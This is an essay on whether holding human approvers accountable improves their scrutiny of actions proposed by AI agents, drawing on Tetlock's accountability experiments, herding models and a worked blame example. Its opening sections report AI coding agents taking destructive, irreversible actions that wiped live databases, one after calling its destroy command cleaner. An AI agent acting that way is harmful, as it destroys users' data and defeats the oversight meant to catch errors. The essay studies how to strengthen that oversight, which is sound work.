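# Does holding people accountable for approving AI actions improve their scrutiny?

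## What it means to hold an approver accountable

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement or choice to someone else, with consequences for how well one does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began publishing experiments on it in the early 1980s, and Aleksovska et al. (2019) counted 266 experiments in 211 studies up to 2016, many of them on auditors, negotiators and managers. Those findings are now relevant to people who approve actions proposed by AI systems. Many organisations want a person, the approver, to accept or reject an action such as a payment or a change to a computer system before it takes effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

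For example, an employee might have to approve commands from an AI coding agent that is reworking the database behind her company's website. The agent asks to run a command described as comparing two versions of the database's layout. Her screen shows the command, a one-line reason, and buttons to approve or refuse it. Such comparisons are usually harmless, but this one needs a scratch database, which the tool empties before it starts, and the agent has entered the address of the live database instead. If she approves the command, the tool will empty the live database.

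The command comes from a real accident. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's account of how Claude Opus 5 ran it and reset all 22 tables of a working site, including users and reviews. Nobody approved the command, because the developer had let the agent run commands on its own. Antipov repeats the usual advice to require confirmation before any command that changes a database's structure or deletes data.

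A confirmation step helps only if the approver checks what the action will affect. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes an evening in February 2026 when his agent began to create a long list of cloud resources that should already have existed. He noticed and stopped it. Later the agent said it would remove the duplicates with a single "destroy" command, which it called cleaner and simpler. "That looked logical," he writes, and he let it run. The command deleted a live course platform holding two and a half years of student work, and Amazon took a day to restore the database. Within about an hour of catching the first mistake, Grigorev had approved a worse one that came with a plausible reason.

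### Who answers to whom, and for what

If the employer decides to "make approvers accountable", it still has to decide most of what that means. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard.

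Two employers can each make a named person answer for every change, yet differ in who shares that responsibility, who judges the approver, what they judge, what standard they use and what the consequences are. At one firm, the approver answers alone to a manager who wants the site finished by Friday. He cares only whether anything broke, she has no rules on what to read before approving, and she loses her job if there is a serious failure. At another firm, she and the engineer who configured the agent answer jointly to a reviewer whom the firm picks at random from another department. The reviewer asks how she checked the change, using a written list that includes the target address. If she answers poorly, she gets a training session, and a good answer counts in her appraisal.

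We have little reason to expect the two approvers to behave alike. Tetlock and Mellers warn that each such variation can affect what people say they think, or how they actually think. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only specialised, carefully built ones make people more self-critical.

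Accountability also depends on what the approver believes. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, treat it as a state of mind. The approver must expect that she might be evaluated, that she may have to explain herself, and that rewards or sanctions depend on the result, even if the evaluation never happens. A rumour of spot checks might therefore make her accountable in this sense, but a policy she has never read does not.

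### The settings on which the evidence turns

Accountability can vary in its timing. Under pre-decisional accountability, the approver knows before she weighs the evidence that she may have to justify her answer. Under post-decisional accountability, she learns this only after she has decided, typically because something went wrong and someone wants to know why she approved it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) names two kinds of thinking that may follow. Pre-emptive self-criticism means looking for objections a critic might raise before taking a position. Defensive bolstering means generating reasons why a position already taken was right.

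Pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability can be hard to separate when people work with agents. An agent may ask for approval of a plan on Monday and of the plan's individual steps on Tuesday. The approver knows on Tuesday that she will have to answer for each step, so her accountability is formally pre-decisional. But she has already approved the plan, and refusing a step would call that decision into question. Tetlock and colleagues expect open-minded thinking only from people who are not constrained by an earlier commitment.

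An approver may know the views of her audience, the person or body she must answer to, or she may only be able to guess at them. She knows what a manager with a Friday deadline wants to hear, and she probably knows that the security team wants the opposite. She cannot tell what a reviewer from another department would prefer. Tetlock and colleagues predict that people who know their audience's views will fall back on the acceptability heuristic, the low-effort strategy of adopting the position they expect the audience to favour.

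An approver can be held accountable for her process or for the outcome. Process accountability means answering for how she reached the decision, such as whether she read the command, looked up the address and confirmed that a recent backup existed. Outcome accountability means answering for how the decision turned out, which here means whether the database still exists. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes most real systems as shifting mixtures of the two. An approver can easily do well on one and badly on the other. If most of an agent's proposals are sound, someone who reads none of them will have good outcomes on most days, while a careful approver can still be unlucky.

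### Responsibility, pay and surveillance

An approver can feel responsible for a database without being accountable for it. Hall and colleagues report that several researchers think responsibility may rest on a person's own values, while accountability requires an external audience that can call for an explanation. Some of the literature, however, treats the two words as synonyms.

Paying an approver a bonus for every bad proposal she catches is different from holding her accountable, since she could collect it without explaining herself to anyone. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, tested the difference on 166 volunteers in Rotterdam. About half expected an interview about their choices and, independently, about half had a chance of playing one of their choices for real money. To keep the money from making anyone feel observed, Vieider identified winners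 only by random numbers, and they collected their prizes in sealed envelopes.

One task presented the same choice twice, worded once as a gain and once as a loss. Participants chose between €25 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of €40 and €20 otherwise. A consistent person would pick the same option both times, but 54% of those who expected no interview switched, compared with 38% of those who expected one. Money made no real difference to switching (48% without it, 45% with it). It did make people gamble less when the choice was worded as a loss, where accountability had no overall effect. The interview's effect was modest and the task is very different from checking a database command, but the results show that paying people and holding them accountable are different interventions.

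Watching people doesn't make them accountable either. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had people grade an essay of their own, and defined accountability as the expectation of having to explain, justify and defend the grade. A log of an approver's clicks identifies her but doesn't require her to give reasons. Accountability has four separate ingredients: the presence of another person, identifiability, expected evaluation and reason-giving. Surveillance software may supply only the first two. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

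### Measuring scrutiny

We can't tell whether accountability improves scrutiny until we can measure scrutiny. Official definitions are based on results. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard requires overseers to step in when outputs are wrong and leave good ones alone.

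An approver's decisions give two rates. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals she refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of sound proposals she refuses. For example, five hypothetical approvers might review the same 100 proposals, 5 of which are bad.

| How the approver decides | Bad proposals refused (of 5) | Sound proposals refused (of 95) | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
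|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 5 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks each proposal | 4 | 1 | 80% | 1% | 95% |
| Refuses a few on a whim | 0 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Refuses whatever looks risky | 4 | 36 | 80% | 38% | 60% |

Approving everything gives the right answer 95 times in 100, but the other five may include the emptied database. Refusing everything stops all five but also blocks all the useful work. Which policy does less harm depends on the stakes. If a bad approval causes a loss of L and a needless refusal causes a loss of D, approving everything loses 5L and refusing everything loses 95D, so refusing everything is better once L exceeds 19 times D. The loss of a database could easily exceed that. But a firm in that position would do better to switch the agent off and do without an approver, because neither policy uses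 the information on her screen.

The approver who checks and the one who refuses on a whim both approve 95 proposals out of 100. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an approver was careful, so companies need other evidence to interpret the rates they record. That evidence is hard to get because a log records clicks but not which proposals were bad. To find out, someone has to plant bad proposals or trace the damage afterwards. If only five proposals in the batch are bad, one more miss lowers the catch rate by 20 percentage points.

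Two of the approvers have the same catch rate, 80%, but differ greatly in skill. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose describing overseers with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones (sensitivity) from how readily she says "bad" (response bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The approver who checks scores about 3.15, the one who refuses whatever looks risky scores about 1.15, and someone who tosses a coin scores zero. An approver who only becomes stricter raises both her catch rate and her false refusal rate, so to raise her catch rate alone she has to notice more about the cases she reviews.

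Seeing more usually takes effort, which researchers can measure by minutes spent, files opened or tests run. Vieider's accountable volunteers spent almost seven minutes longer on their questionnaire. Much of Tetlock's work uses a subtler sign of effort called integrative complexity. It is a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of a question a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. In the examples that Tetlock and colleagues print, a flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1. A writer torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scores 3, and one who says when each consideration should prevail scores 5. The score does not measure correctness, so an approver who rightly wrote "that is the live database, refuse" would presumably still get a 1.

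Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have changed the answer. Speed is not part of the definition, because an expert may need only four seconds to read an address, while a novice may stare at a command for ten minutes without learning anything that would make her refuse. An Amazon engineer says in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing its code.

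### Errors that come from trusting the machine

Automation bias refers to errors people make by relying on an automated aid instead of checking, and it takes two forms. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. The agent's one-line reason does not mention that the tool will empty a database, so the approver never looks for the address. Grigorev made the same kind of error when he did not notice the agent unpack an old file that listed the live platform among the things to be destroyed. In a commission error, the person follows the aid despite better evidence against it. The approver would commit one if she recognised the live address on her screen but approved the command anyway because the agent had called it a comparison.

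Bad proposals do not always look bad, so both errors are easy to make. David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit described to Nolan a piece of AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have brought down the company's database.

### Three ways an approver might respond

Telling the approver in advance that she may have to justify her decision could make her check more. She would look up the address and ask what the tool does to a scratch database. Her catch rate would rise, her false refusal rate would stay the same, and she would spend longer on each proposal. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people took evidence against their first idea more seriously.

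Accountability could also make her approve by reflex, if approving is easier to defend than refusing. She could say that the agent recommended the change, the manager wanted it, and everyone else approves such changes. Any extra effort would then go into writing the note that explains her approval, which doesn't make the live database safer.

The approver could also refuse defensively, turning down any change she would not want to explain. She will be held accountable for an approval that goes wrong, but nobody is likely to question her about a change that never happened. Tetlock and Mellers list risk aversion among the documented side effects of accountability. Defensive refusal also raises her catch rate, so a firm that counts only the bad proposals she stopped cannot tell whether she is checking better or just refusing more.

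## Theories of how people respond when they must justify a choice

By the mid-1980s, experimenters had seen some accountable people conform, some think harder and some defend their existing views more firmly, but did not agree on when to expect each response. Tetlock offered an explanation in a 1985 essay and developed it in 1992 as the social contingency model. Meanwhile, economists were asking what a calculating person would do if her career depended on looking competent. Both theories can explain why someone might approve a command that she has reason to doubt, but the reasons differ, and an employer who acts on the wrong one could make things worse.

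### The social contingency model

Most research on judgement at the time tested people in laboratories where they answered to nobody. Tetlock proposed studying the decision maker as a politician instead. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his essay, he started by assuming that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer to make up their minds with as little work as possible. The rest of the model follows from working out which way of keeping an audience's approval would take the least effort in a given situation.

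When a person knows what her audience thinks and has not yet taken a position, the easiest response is the acceptability heuristic, which means choosing what the audience is likely to accept. An approver who answers to the manager with the Friday deadline approves the database command, and one who answers to a security team still wary after a breach refuses it. Neither looks up the address. The same strategy can produce both reflexive approval and defensive refusal, and replacing the manager with the security team would only swap one kind of error for the other. Tetlock and Mellers expect only such a swap from any form of accountability that changes neither people's ability nor how they use information.

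Conformity of this kind can be sincere. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift their attitudes unconsciously towards what they take to be the prevailing view, so an approver might sincerely report that the command looked fine to her. Conforming may also sometimes take thought, since in a 1989 test of the model people moved towards a known audience's views only when they had time to think first.

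If she does not know what her audience thinks, she cannot copy its opinion, but she can still protect herself by pre-emptive self-criticism. A critic who saw the command on her screen would obviously ask, "Which scratch database, and how did you know it was the right one?" Once she has thought of that question, she can check the answer. Her catch rate should then rise without a matching rise in false refusals.

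Under this model, the approver has a reason to think of objections, but not necessarily to open the configuration file. She could write a balanced paragraph on the risks of database comparisons and never learn that the address is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues also considered whether people facing an unknown audience would lazily move to the middle of the scale, where they could not disagree sharply with anyone. An approver with only two buttons has no middle option, but one who can also pass the request to a colleague might do so far too often.

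Once people have committed to a position, they do not want to appear to lack conviction, so they put most of their effort into defensive bolstering. An approver who has accepted forty similar commands would have a lot to explain if she refused the forty-first on grounds that also applied to the others. The model predicts that she will look for reasons why this one is fine too, and that extra accountability for the whole series will make her look harder for those reasons and less likely to see the problem.

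People can combine these strategies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that someone facing an unknown audience might shift her views towards what she guesses the audience believes, while also criticising her own reasoning. This mixed response is probably typical of approvers at work.

### Can an approver's audience be unknown?

Tetlock told Beck that accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. An experimenter can meet the second condition by promising participants a conversation with a stranger. It is harder to meet at work, where the employer has paid for the agent, built it into the approver's working day and perhaps announced how many hours it will save. Whatever the written policy says, the approver can infer that her employer wants most of the agent's work to go through.

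One reply is that people can want the agent to succeed in general without having an opinion on this command. The employer also pays her to stop bad commands. People can know a liberal's position on capital punishment, but nobody in management has a position on whether a database address is right. If the address turns out to be live, they will all wish she had refused. The surest way to agree with them is to find out whether it is, so even someone who only wants to conform ought to check.

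Accountability improves scrutiny only if a quick guess about what the audience wants is not good enough. When most proposals are sound, "they would want me to approve this" is usually right. The audience must also learn the outcome. A manager will hear about a delayed release the same afternoon, but a change that slowly corrupts customer records might surface months later, or never.

How predictable the audience is matters more than whether it is known. Randomly chosen reviewers from other departments are less predictable than a manager, but they have to be able to understand the command. A reviewer who can't would be unpredictable but easy to satisfy, and the approver would have little reason to respect him. Planting bad proposals would also help, because the approver would know that her employer sometimes wants a refusal, but not when.

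Tetlock was interested in multiple advocacy, Alexander George's term for an arrangement in which people from different parts of an organisation argue the options in a structured, balanced debate. George thought it crucial that the top leaders' views stay unknown. A firm might manage this for a big migration, with one engineer arguing for the agent's plan and another against it. It could hardly do so for forty commands in a morning, and leaders who bought the agent have already partly revealed their views. Experiments with strangers therefore probably overstate what an employer would gain just by announcing that someone will review approvals.

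### Wanting to look competent

Tetlock assumes that decision makers want approval and dislike effort. In the economists' models, decision makers want others to think they are capable, and may put some effort into working out how to appear so. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers with this motive may copy each other's investments and ignore useful information of their own.

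Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, illustrate the argument with an example of two managers who decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers all receive the same informative signal, while the others receive noise. The first manager follows her signal. The second sees that choice, receives her own signal, and knows that her employer will judge her after the investment has paid off or failed.

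Suppose her signal contradicts the first manager's choice. If she follows it and is wrong, she looks incompetent. If she copies the first manager and both are wrong, their employers can put it down to bad luck, because two able managers would have received the same misleading signal. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that copying "preserves the fog" around her ability, so she copies whatever her signal. Tetlock and Mellers describe this attitude as "they can't fire all of us". A third and a fourth manager would do the same, and many managers could end up agreeing on the basis of one person's evidence.

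An approver who reviews an agent's request is in much the same position as the second manager. If she approves a command that deletes the database, she can point out that a very capable system made the same mistake, whereas if she refuses a harmless command, she is wrong on her own. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later model, adds that people herd more when their information is highly correlated. They herd less when they already have a high reputation, because it gives them confidence in their own signals and protects them if things go badly. Both results are reasons to worry about a new recruit who sees only the agent's own summary, since she has little reputation and her information comes from the agent.

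Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding generally does not require able managers to make correlated errors, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. In the simplest, symmetrical version of the model, correlated errors are necessary only if the investment is exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. If success is more likely, a pessimistic signal is a slight sign of a poor judge, so a manager has a reason to hide it. Even a manager with nobody to copy will act on her signal only if it is accurate enough to outweigh what everyone already believes. By the same logic, if an agent's proposals are sound 95% of the time, an approver whose checks are right less often than that would best protect her reputation by ignoring them. The model ties her reputation to being right and leaves out how much damage each kind of mistake does.

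People also copy others for reasons unrelated to reputation. An approver may think the agent knows more than she does. Bikhchandani and Sharma show how sensible deference can lead to wrong choices when people decide in sequence and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If each person's own evidence is right 55% of the time, the group eventually settles on the wrong option about 43% of the time, hardly better than the 45% for one person judging alone. A firm that requires several sign-offs in sequence could have this problem even if nobody fears for her job. Having each approver record what she found would then help more than threatening her.

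An approver can also feel pressure to conform when nobody has made the decision before her. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) models managers who care about today's share price and investors who already have opinions about what firms should do. Suppose investors favour a new factory and believe that managers act on what they know. If a manager builds it, investors infer that her private information agrees with their view, and the share price rises. If she doesn't, they infer that her information conflicts with their view and become less sure. A manager who knows that the factory is a poor idea is therefore tempted to build it anyway. Brandenburger and Polak find that firms may still follow investors' prior opinion even when a great many informed firms face a similar decision, and that trying to raise the current share price wastes more information than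 herding among firms that maximise profits.

Brandenburger and Polak's case looks very like Tetlock's case of an audience whose views are known. The approver gives the manager with the Friday deadline the answer he expects, and he judges her that day, before anyone knows how the change worked out. But Tetlock's approver never looked up the address, whereas Brandenburger and Polak's has better information than her audience and suppresses it. A firm could tell the two apart by checking which files each approver opened before saying yes. Training and better screens might help an approver who doesn't look, but they wouldn't help one who has looked and keeps quiet.

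### When watching decisions backfires

Whether watching approvers more closely would fix these problems depends on what the employer watches. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about what an employee did from information about how it turned out, and finds that the first kind can make decisions worse.

His example is a fund manager who must choose between blue-chip shares and small technology firms, each equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a technology boom but can only guess when blue chips are going to do better, and a poor one always guesses. Choosing technology is therefore a sign of talent. If investors see the portfolio and believe that managers follow their signals, a manager who picks technology correctly raises their estimate of the chance that she is able from 1/2 to 2/3, and one who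 misses a technology boom lowers it to zero. When blue chips do better, the estimate stays at 1/2 whichever she picked. Choosing technology can help a manager's reputation and never hurts it, so every manager wants to choose it whatever her signal. If they all do, they are right half the time and investors learn nothing about who is able.

If investors see only the returns, a manager can impress them only by being right, so she follows her signal and is right 5/8 of the time. Prat suggests this may help explain why American pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with their managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly saw returns. That comparison fits his model but does not test it, because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

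An approver could be biased towards refusing or approving, depending on which answer her firm associates with talent. She has a reason to refuse changes she sees nothing wrong with if colleagues admire engineers who spot hidden flaws, and a reason to approve if they admire quick, unfussy ones. Tetlock expects an audience with unknown views to make her more self-critical, but under Prat's assumptions, a reviewer with no opinion about the command could still push her towards the answer that looks clever.

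According to Prat, observing decisions does damage only when one answer is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. Otherwise, it helps an employer learn who is good. He also finds that employers can observe decisions more safely when they are more likely to observe results, because someone who bluffs then risks a visible failure. A firm that reads the approval log every week but seldom traces what the approved changes did has little of this protection. It may also never learn what a refused command would have done, a problem that Prat's investors do not have.

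### Recommendations that make disagreement costly

An agent's request for approval is also a recommendation to approve. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people who suffer more from a mistake if they made it against an algorithm's advice. In the main example, a judge releases a defendant after the algorithm has advised jail. If the defendant then commits a crime, the judge suffers more than she would have without the advice. The reason could be audits and public anger, or loss aversion if she treats the recommended action as her reference point.

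This extra penalty makes people follow the recommendation more often than their information justifies. As it grows without limit, they overrule the algorithm only when they are certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that advice can then be worse than no advice, because people disregard what they know. The effect is strongest when the evidence is unclear and disappears when a person can be sure of the answer. An approver who only has a bad feeling about a command therefore has much more to fear from overruling the agent than one who has confirmed that the address belongs to the live database.

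The mechanism doesn't require an audience with a preference, as Tetlock's model does, or doubt about the approver's ability, as the reputation models do. It can also work in the other direction, making the approver too reluctant to approve when a separate safety tool advises refusal. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when it is least certain. A coding agent can't ask for permission without proposing something, but the firm could hide the agent's reassuring one-line reason until the approver has looked at the command.

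### A worked example of blame

A hypothetical example shows how blame can determine whether an approver checks an agent's proposals. Suppose that 5% of the proposals are bad, and that the approver can run a check that flags 80% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. Out of 2,000 proposals, 100 are bad. The check flags 80 of those, along with 95 of the 1,900 good ones. So 80 of the 175 flagged proposals are bad (45.7%), compared with 20 of the 1,825 that pass (1.1%).

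The organisation loses 10 from each bad approval and 1 from each needless refusal. If the approver approves everything, it loses 0.5 per proposal on average (0.05 × 10). If she refuses what the check flags and approves the rest, it loses 0.1475, made up of 0.1 from bad proposals the check misses and 0.0475 from good proposals she refuses. Using the check therefore reduces the average loss by 0.3525 per proposal.

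The approver may not care about the organisation's losses. Let b1 be the blame she expects for a bad approval and b2 the blame for refusing a good proposal, and let q be the probability that the proposal in front of her is bad. If she approves, her expected blame is q × b1. If she refuses, it is (1 − q) × b2. Refusing is better for her when

q × b1 > (1 − q) × b2, which rearranges to q > b2/(b1 + b2).

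McLaughlin and Spiess derive a threshold of the same form from how bad each of the two errors is. The check's usefulness to her depends on where that threshold falls.

| Blame for a bad approval (b1) | Blame for a needless refusal (b2) | Refuse if q exceeds | Flagged proposal (q = 0.457) | Unflagged proposal (q = 0.011) | Blame the check saves her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | Approve | Approve | 0 |
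| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 | Refuse | Approve | 0.3525 |

With b1 = 1 and b2 = 2, she approves everything, including what the check flags, and with b1 = 10 and b2 = 0, she refuses everything, including what passes. The check cannot change her answer in either case, so it is worthless to her, although its value to the organisation is unchanged. Tetlock and Mellers mention the view, attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. An approver who refused any proposal with more than a 1% chance of being bad would refuse even those that pass the check, because 1.1% of them are bad.

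Blaming an approver equally for both errors, which amounts to judging her by how often she is right, does not work either. She is right 94.25% of the time if she follows the check and 95% of the time if she approves everything, so she does better by ignoring the warnings. Raising the punishment for both errors by the same factor doesn't help, because multiplying b1 and b2 by a hundred leaves the threshold unchanged.

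The check is worth running only in the last row, where blame matches the organisation's losses. If overruling the agent carries extra blame, as McLaughlin and Spiess suppose, b2 rises, and once it passes about 8.4 the approver starts approving flagged proposals again. Finding out how people actually divide blame between the two errors takes experiments. The rule also assumes that the approver accepts q. If she has already defended the agent's plan, she may dismiss a warning as a false alarm, and if she treats a flagged proposal as no riskier than any other, she will approve it however well her employer has set the blame.

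Checking also takes effort. Suppose that checking one proposal is as bad for her as 0.1 units of blame, and that she is blamed only for decisions the firm audits. With b1 = 10 and b2 = 1, checking is worth the effort if the audit rate times 0.3525 is more than 0.1, so the firm must audit more than about 28% of decisions. Below that rate, she approves everything without checking.

That figure assumes that the firm discovers both kinds of error only through audits, but it would notice an emptied database without one. Suppose instead that the firm discovers every bad approval, but discovers needless refusals only when it audits them, at a rate a. If the approver refuses everything, she then receives blame of 0.95 × a. If she checks, she spends 0.1 in effort and receives blame of 0.1 for the bad proposals she misses and 0.0475 × a for the good ones she refuses. Checking gives her the lower total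 only if the firm audits more than about 22% of refusals. Below that rate, she refuses everything unchecked, even though b1 and b2 are the same.

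## Laboratory evidence that accountability changes how people think

During the 1980s Tetlock and his colleagues tested the ideas behind the social contingency model in a series of experiments, mostly on students. An experimenter promised some participants that their answers would be anonymous and told others that they would have to justify theirs, usually in a tape-recorded conversation. Everyone otherwise did the same task, so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to whether participants expected to justify their answers.

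### The early experiments

In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues and had them write down their private thoughts. According to Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, people who knew their audience's views leaned towards those views, while people who didn't know them wrote thoughts with higher integrative complexity.

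Tetlock's other 1983 experiment tested for an actual error. He asked 72 students to act as jurors in a murder case and varied the order in which they read the evidence for and against the defendant. The order should not have affected their verdicts, but students who did not expect to be questioned gave too much weight to what they read first, a bias known as the primacy effect. *A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability eliminated the bias and helped students remember more of the evidence.

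Accountability had this effect only on students who knew before they started reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards didn't help, presumably because they had already made up their minds about Mr Grey while reading. Unlike the students, an approver can reread the command, but she has little reason to if she has just judged it harmless.

The early study most relevant to approvers is Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), because its participants' judgments could be checked against right answers. Students saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted the same people's answers to another 16. Students who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted more accurately, and had confidence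 closer to their actual success rate. Students who learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers did worse on all these measures, as did students who never had to justify their predictions.

Tetlock and Boettger found that more complex thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. This is the best early evidence that pre-emptive self-criticism can make people more accurate as well as more even-handed. The effect seems specific to accountability. Tetlock and colleagues note that people become more overconfident when a task seems more important, whereas accountability made them less so. Reminding an approver how important the database is may therefore help less than telling her that someone will ask how she checked the command.

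### Thinking before or after taking a position

In 1989, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three strategies in Tetlock's model together, which none of the experiments above did. Their study used 325 students and four policy issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group answered to nobody. These students identified their pages only by a number they chose, and the experimenter told them that researchers at another institution would analyse what they wrote. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another student on tape. One group knew nothing about this student, one had heard that the student was consistently liberal, and one had heard that the student was consistently conservative.

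The researchers also varied the order of the two tasks. Half the students had five minutes to write down their thoughts on an issue before they rated the policy on 7-point scales as fair or unfair, wise or foolish, and good or bad. The other half gave their ratings first. Two trained scorers scored the texts for integrative complexity. One of them knew neither the hypotheses nor which group a text came from, and the researchers used that person's score whenever the two disagreed.

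| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

*Complexity runs from 1 to 7. Attitudes also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.*

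Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience scored 2.05, clearly higher than any other group. The pattern held on three of the four issues, and the fourth, tuition fees, showed a weaker trend in the same direction. The improvement was modest, since even the highest-scoring group averaged only about halfway between a one-sided statement (1) and a text that recognises two sides (3).

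These students' average attitude was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of students who weren't accountable to anyone, so they hadn't simply moved to the middle of the scale.

When students stated their position first, accountability had the opposite effect. Those facing an unknown audience scored 1.39, 0.66 lower than students who had the same audience but wrote their thoughts first. All three accountable groups scored below the students who answered to nobody, although the difference was borderline for the group facing a conservative audience.

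Students' thinking became measurably simpler only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it. Those who answered to nobody scored about the same whether they wrote first (1.56) or rated first (1.64). Tetlock and colleagues had expected even private commitment to simplify people's thinking somewhat, because people like to feel consistent.

Every accountable student knew about the coming conversation before giving any opinion, so by the usual definition they all had pre-decisional accountability, the helpful kind. The harm came from committing to an opinion before thinking. Telling approvers in advance that they will have to justify their decisions is therefore not enough, and an employer who does so could still get defensive bolstering if the approval screen leads them to commit before they have thought.

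Suppose the screen shows the database command above two buttons and asks the approver for a reason only after she has clicked one. If she approves the command, she writes her reason knowing that a reviewer may read it and that she has already said yes, much like the students who gave their ratings first. The experiment suggests that she will write a one-sided case for the command. If the buttons stay inactive until she has filled in the reason box, she may notice that she can't say which database the tool will empty.

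Two things weaken the parallel. The students who rated first wrote their thoughts afterwards, so their scores reflect how they justified a position, not how carefully they reached it. Some may have seen both sides before rating and then written down only one. Similarly, a one-sided note in an approval log is poor evidence that the approver never thought about the risks. An approver can also decide before she types anything, and then moving the box changes nothing. The students also had five minutes for each issue, and at that rate an approver would need more than three hours to review forty commands.

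### Agreeing with the audience takes thought

Students who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them, as the model predicts. The average attitude rose from 4.80 to about 5.5 with a liberal audience and fell to about 4.4 with a conservative one. Surprisingly, this happened only among students who had written down their thoughts before rating the policies. Those who rated the policies straight away gave nearly the same answers whoever they expected to meet.

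Tetlock and colleagues had called conformity a heuristic because they thought it was a well-practised, almost automatic response. If so, students should have conformed at least as much when they had no time to think. The students' written thoughts suggest another explanation. Those expecting a liberal listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones, and when the researchers controlled for the balance of these thoughts, the audience's influence shrank considerably. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the students had tried to see the issues as their future partner would, and had partly persuaded themselves.

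At least in this experiment, the acceptability heuristic didn't save people much thought. People may still conform without thinking in other settings, because working out a stranger's view of nuclear weapons takes some imagination, while office workers usually already know what their manager wants.

The result also limits what an employer could gain from giving approvers more time. In the 1989 data, time to think produced clearly more complex thoughts only when the students didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. An approver who answers to that manager might spend a compulsory pause working out why he is right. She might tell herself that the change is urgent, the agent has been reliable all week, and comparisons are usually harmless. The pause could then make her more convinced without giving her any new information.

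An audience known to disagree may help a little. Most of these students were liberal, and those who wrote their thoughts before meeting a conservative listed as balanced a mix of arguments as those facing an unknown audience. On average, 74% of their thoughts fell on the dominant side, compared with 82% for students who answered to nobody. But they scored lower on complexity than the unknown-audience group because they connected the opposing considerations less well. An approver inclined to say yes who must answer to a sceptical security engineer might likewise think of more objections, although she might also just start saying no.

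### What opinions about nuclear weapons can tell an employer

Capital punishment has no right answer, so the 1989 experiment could not test accuracy. Tetlock and Kim's results give reason to hope that more complex thinking leads to more accurate judgement, at least when judging a person's character from scattered answers. It is unclear whether the same holds for database commands, where a few facts usually determine the right answer.

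In all these studies, the experimenter either gave participants the evidence or asked for opinions they could form from what they already knew. Participants never had to search for information, which an approver must do when the answer is in a file she hasn't opened.

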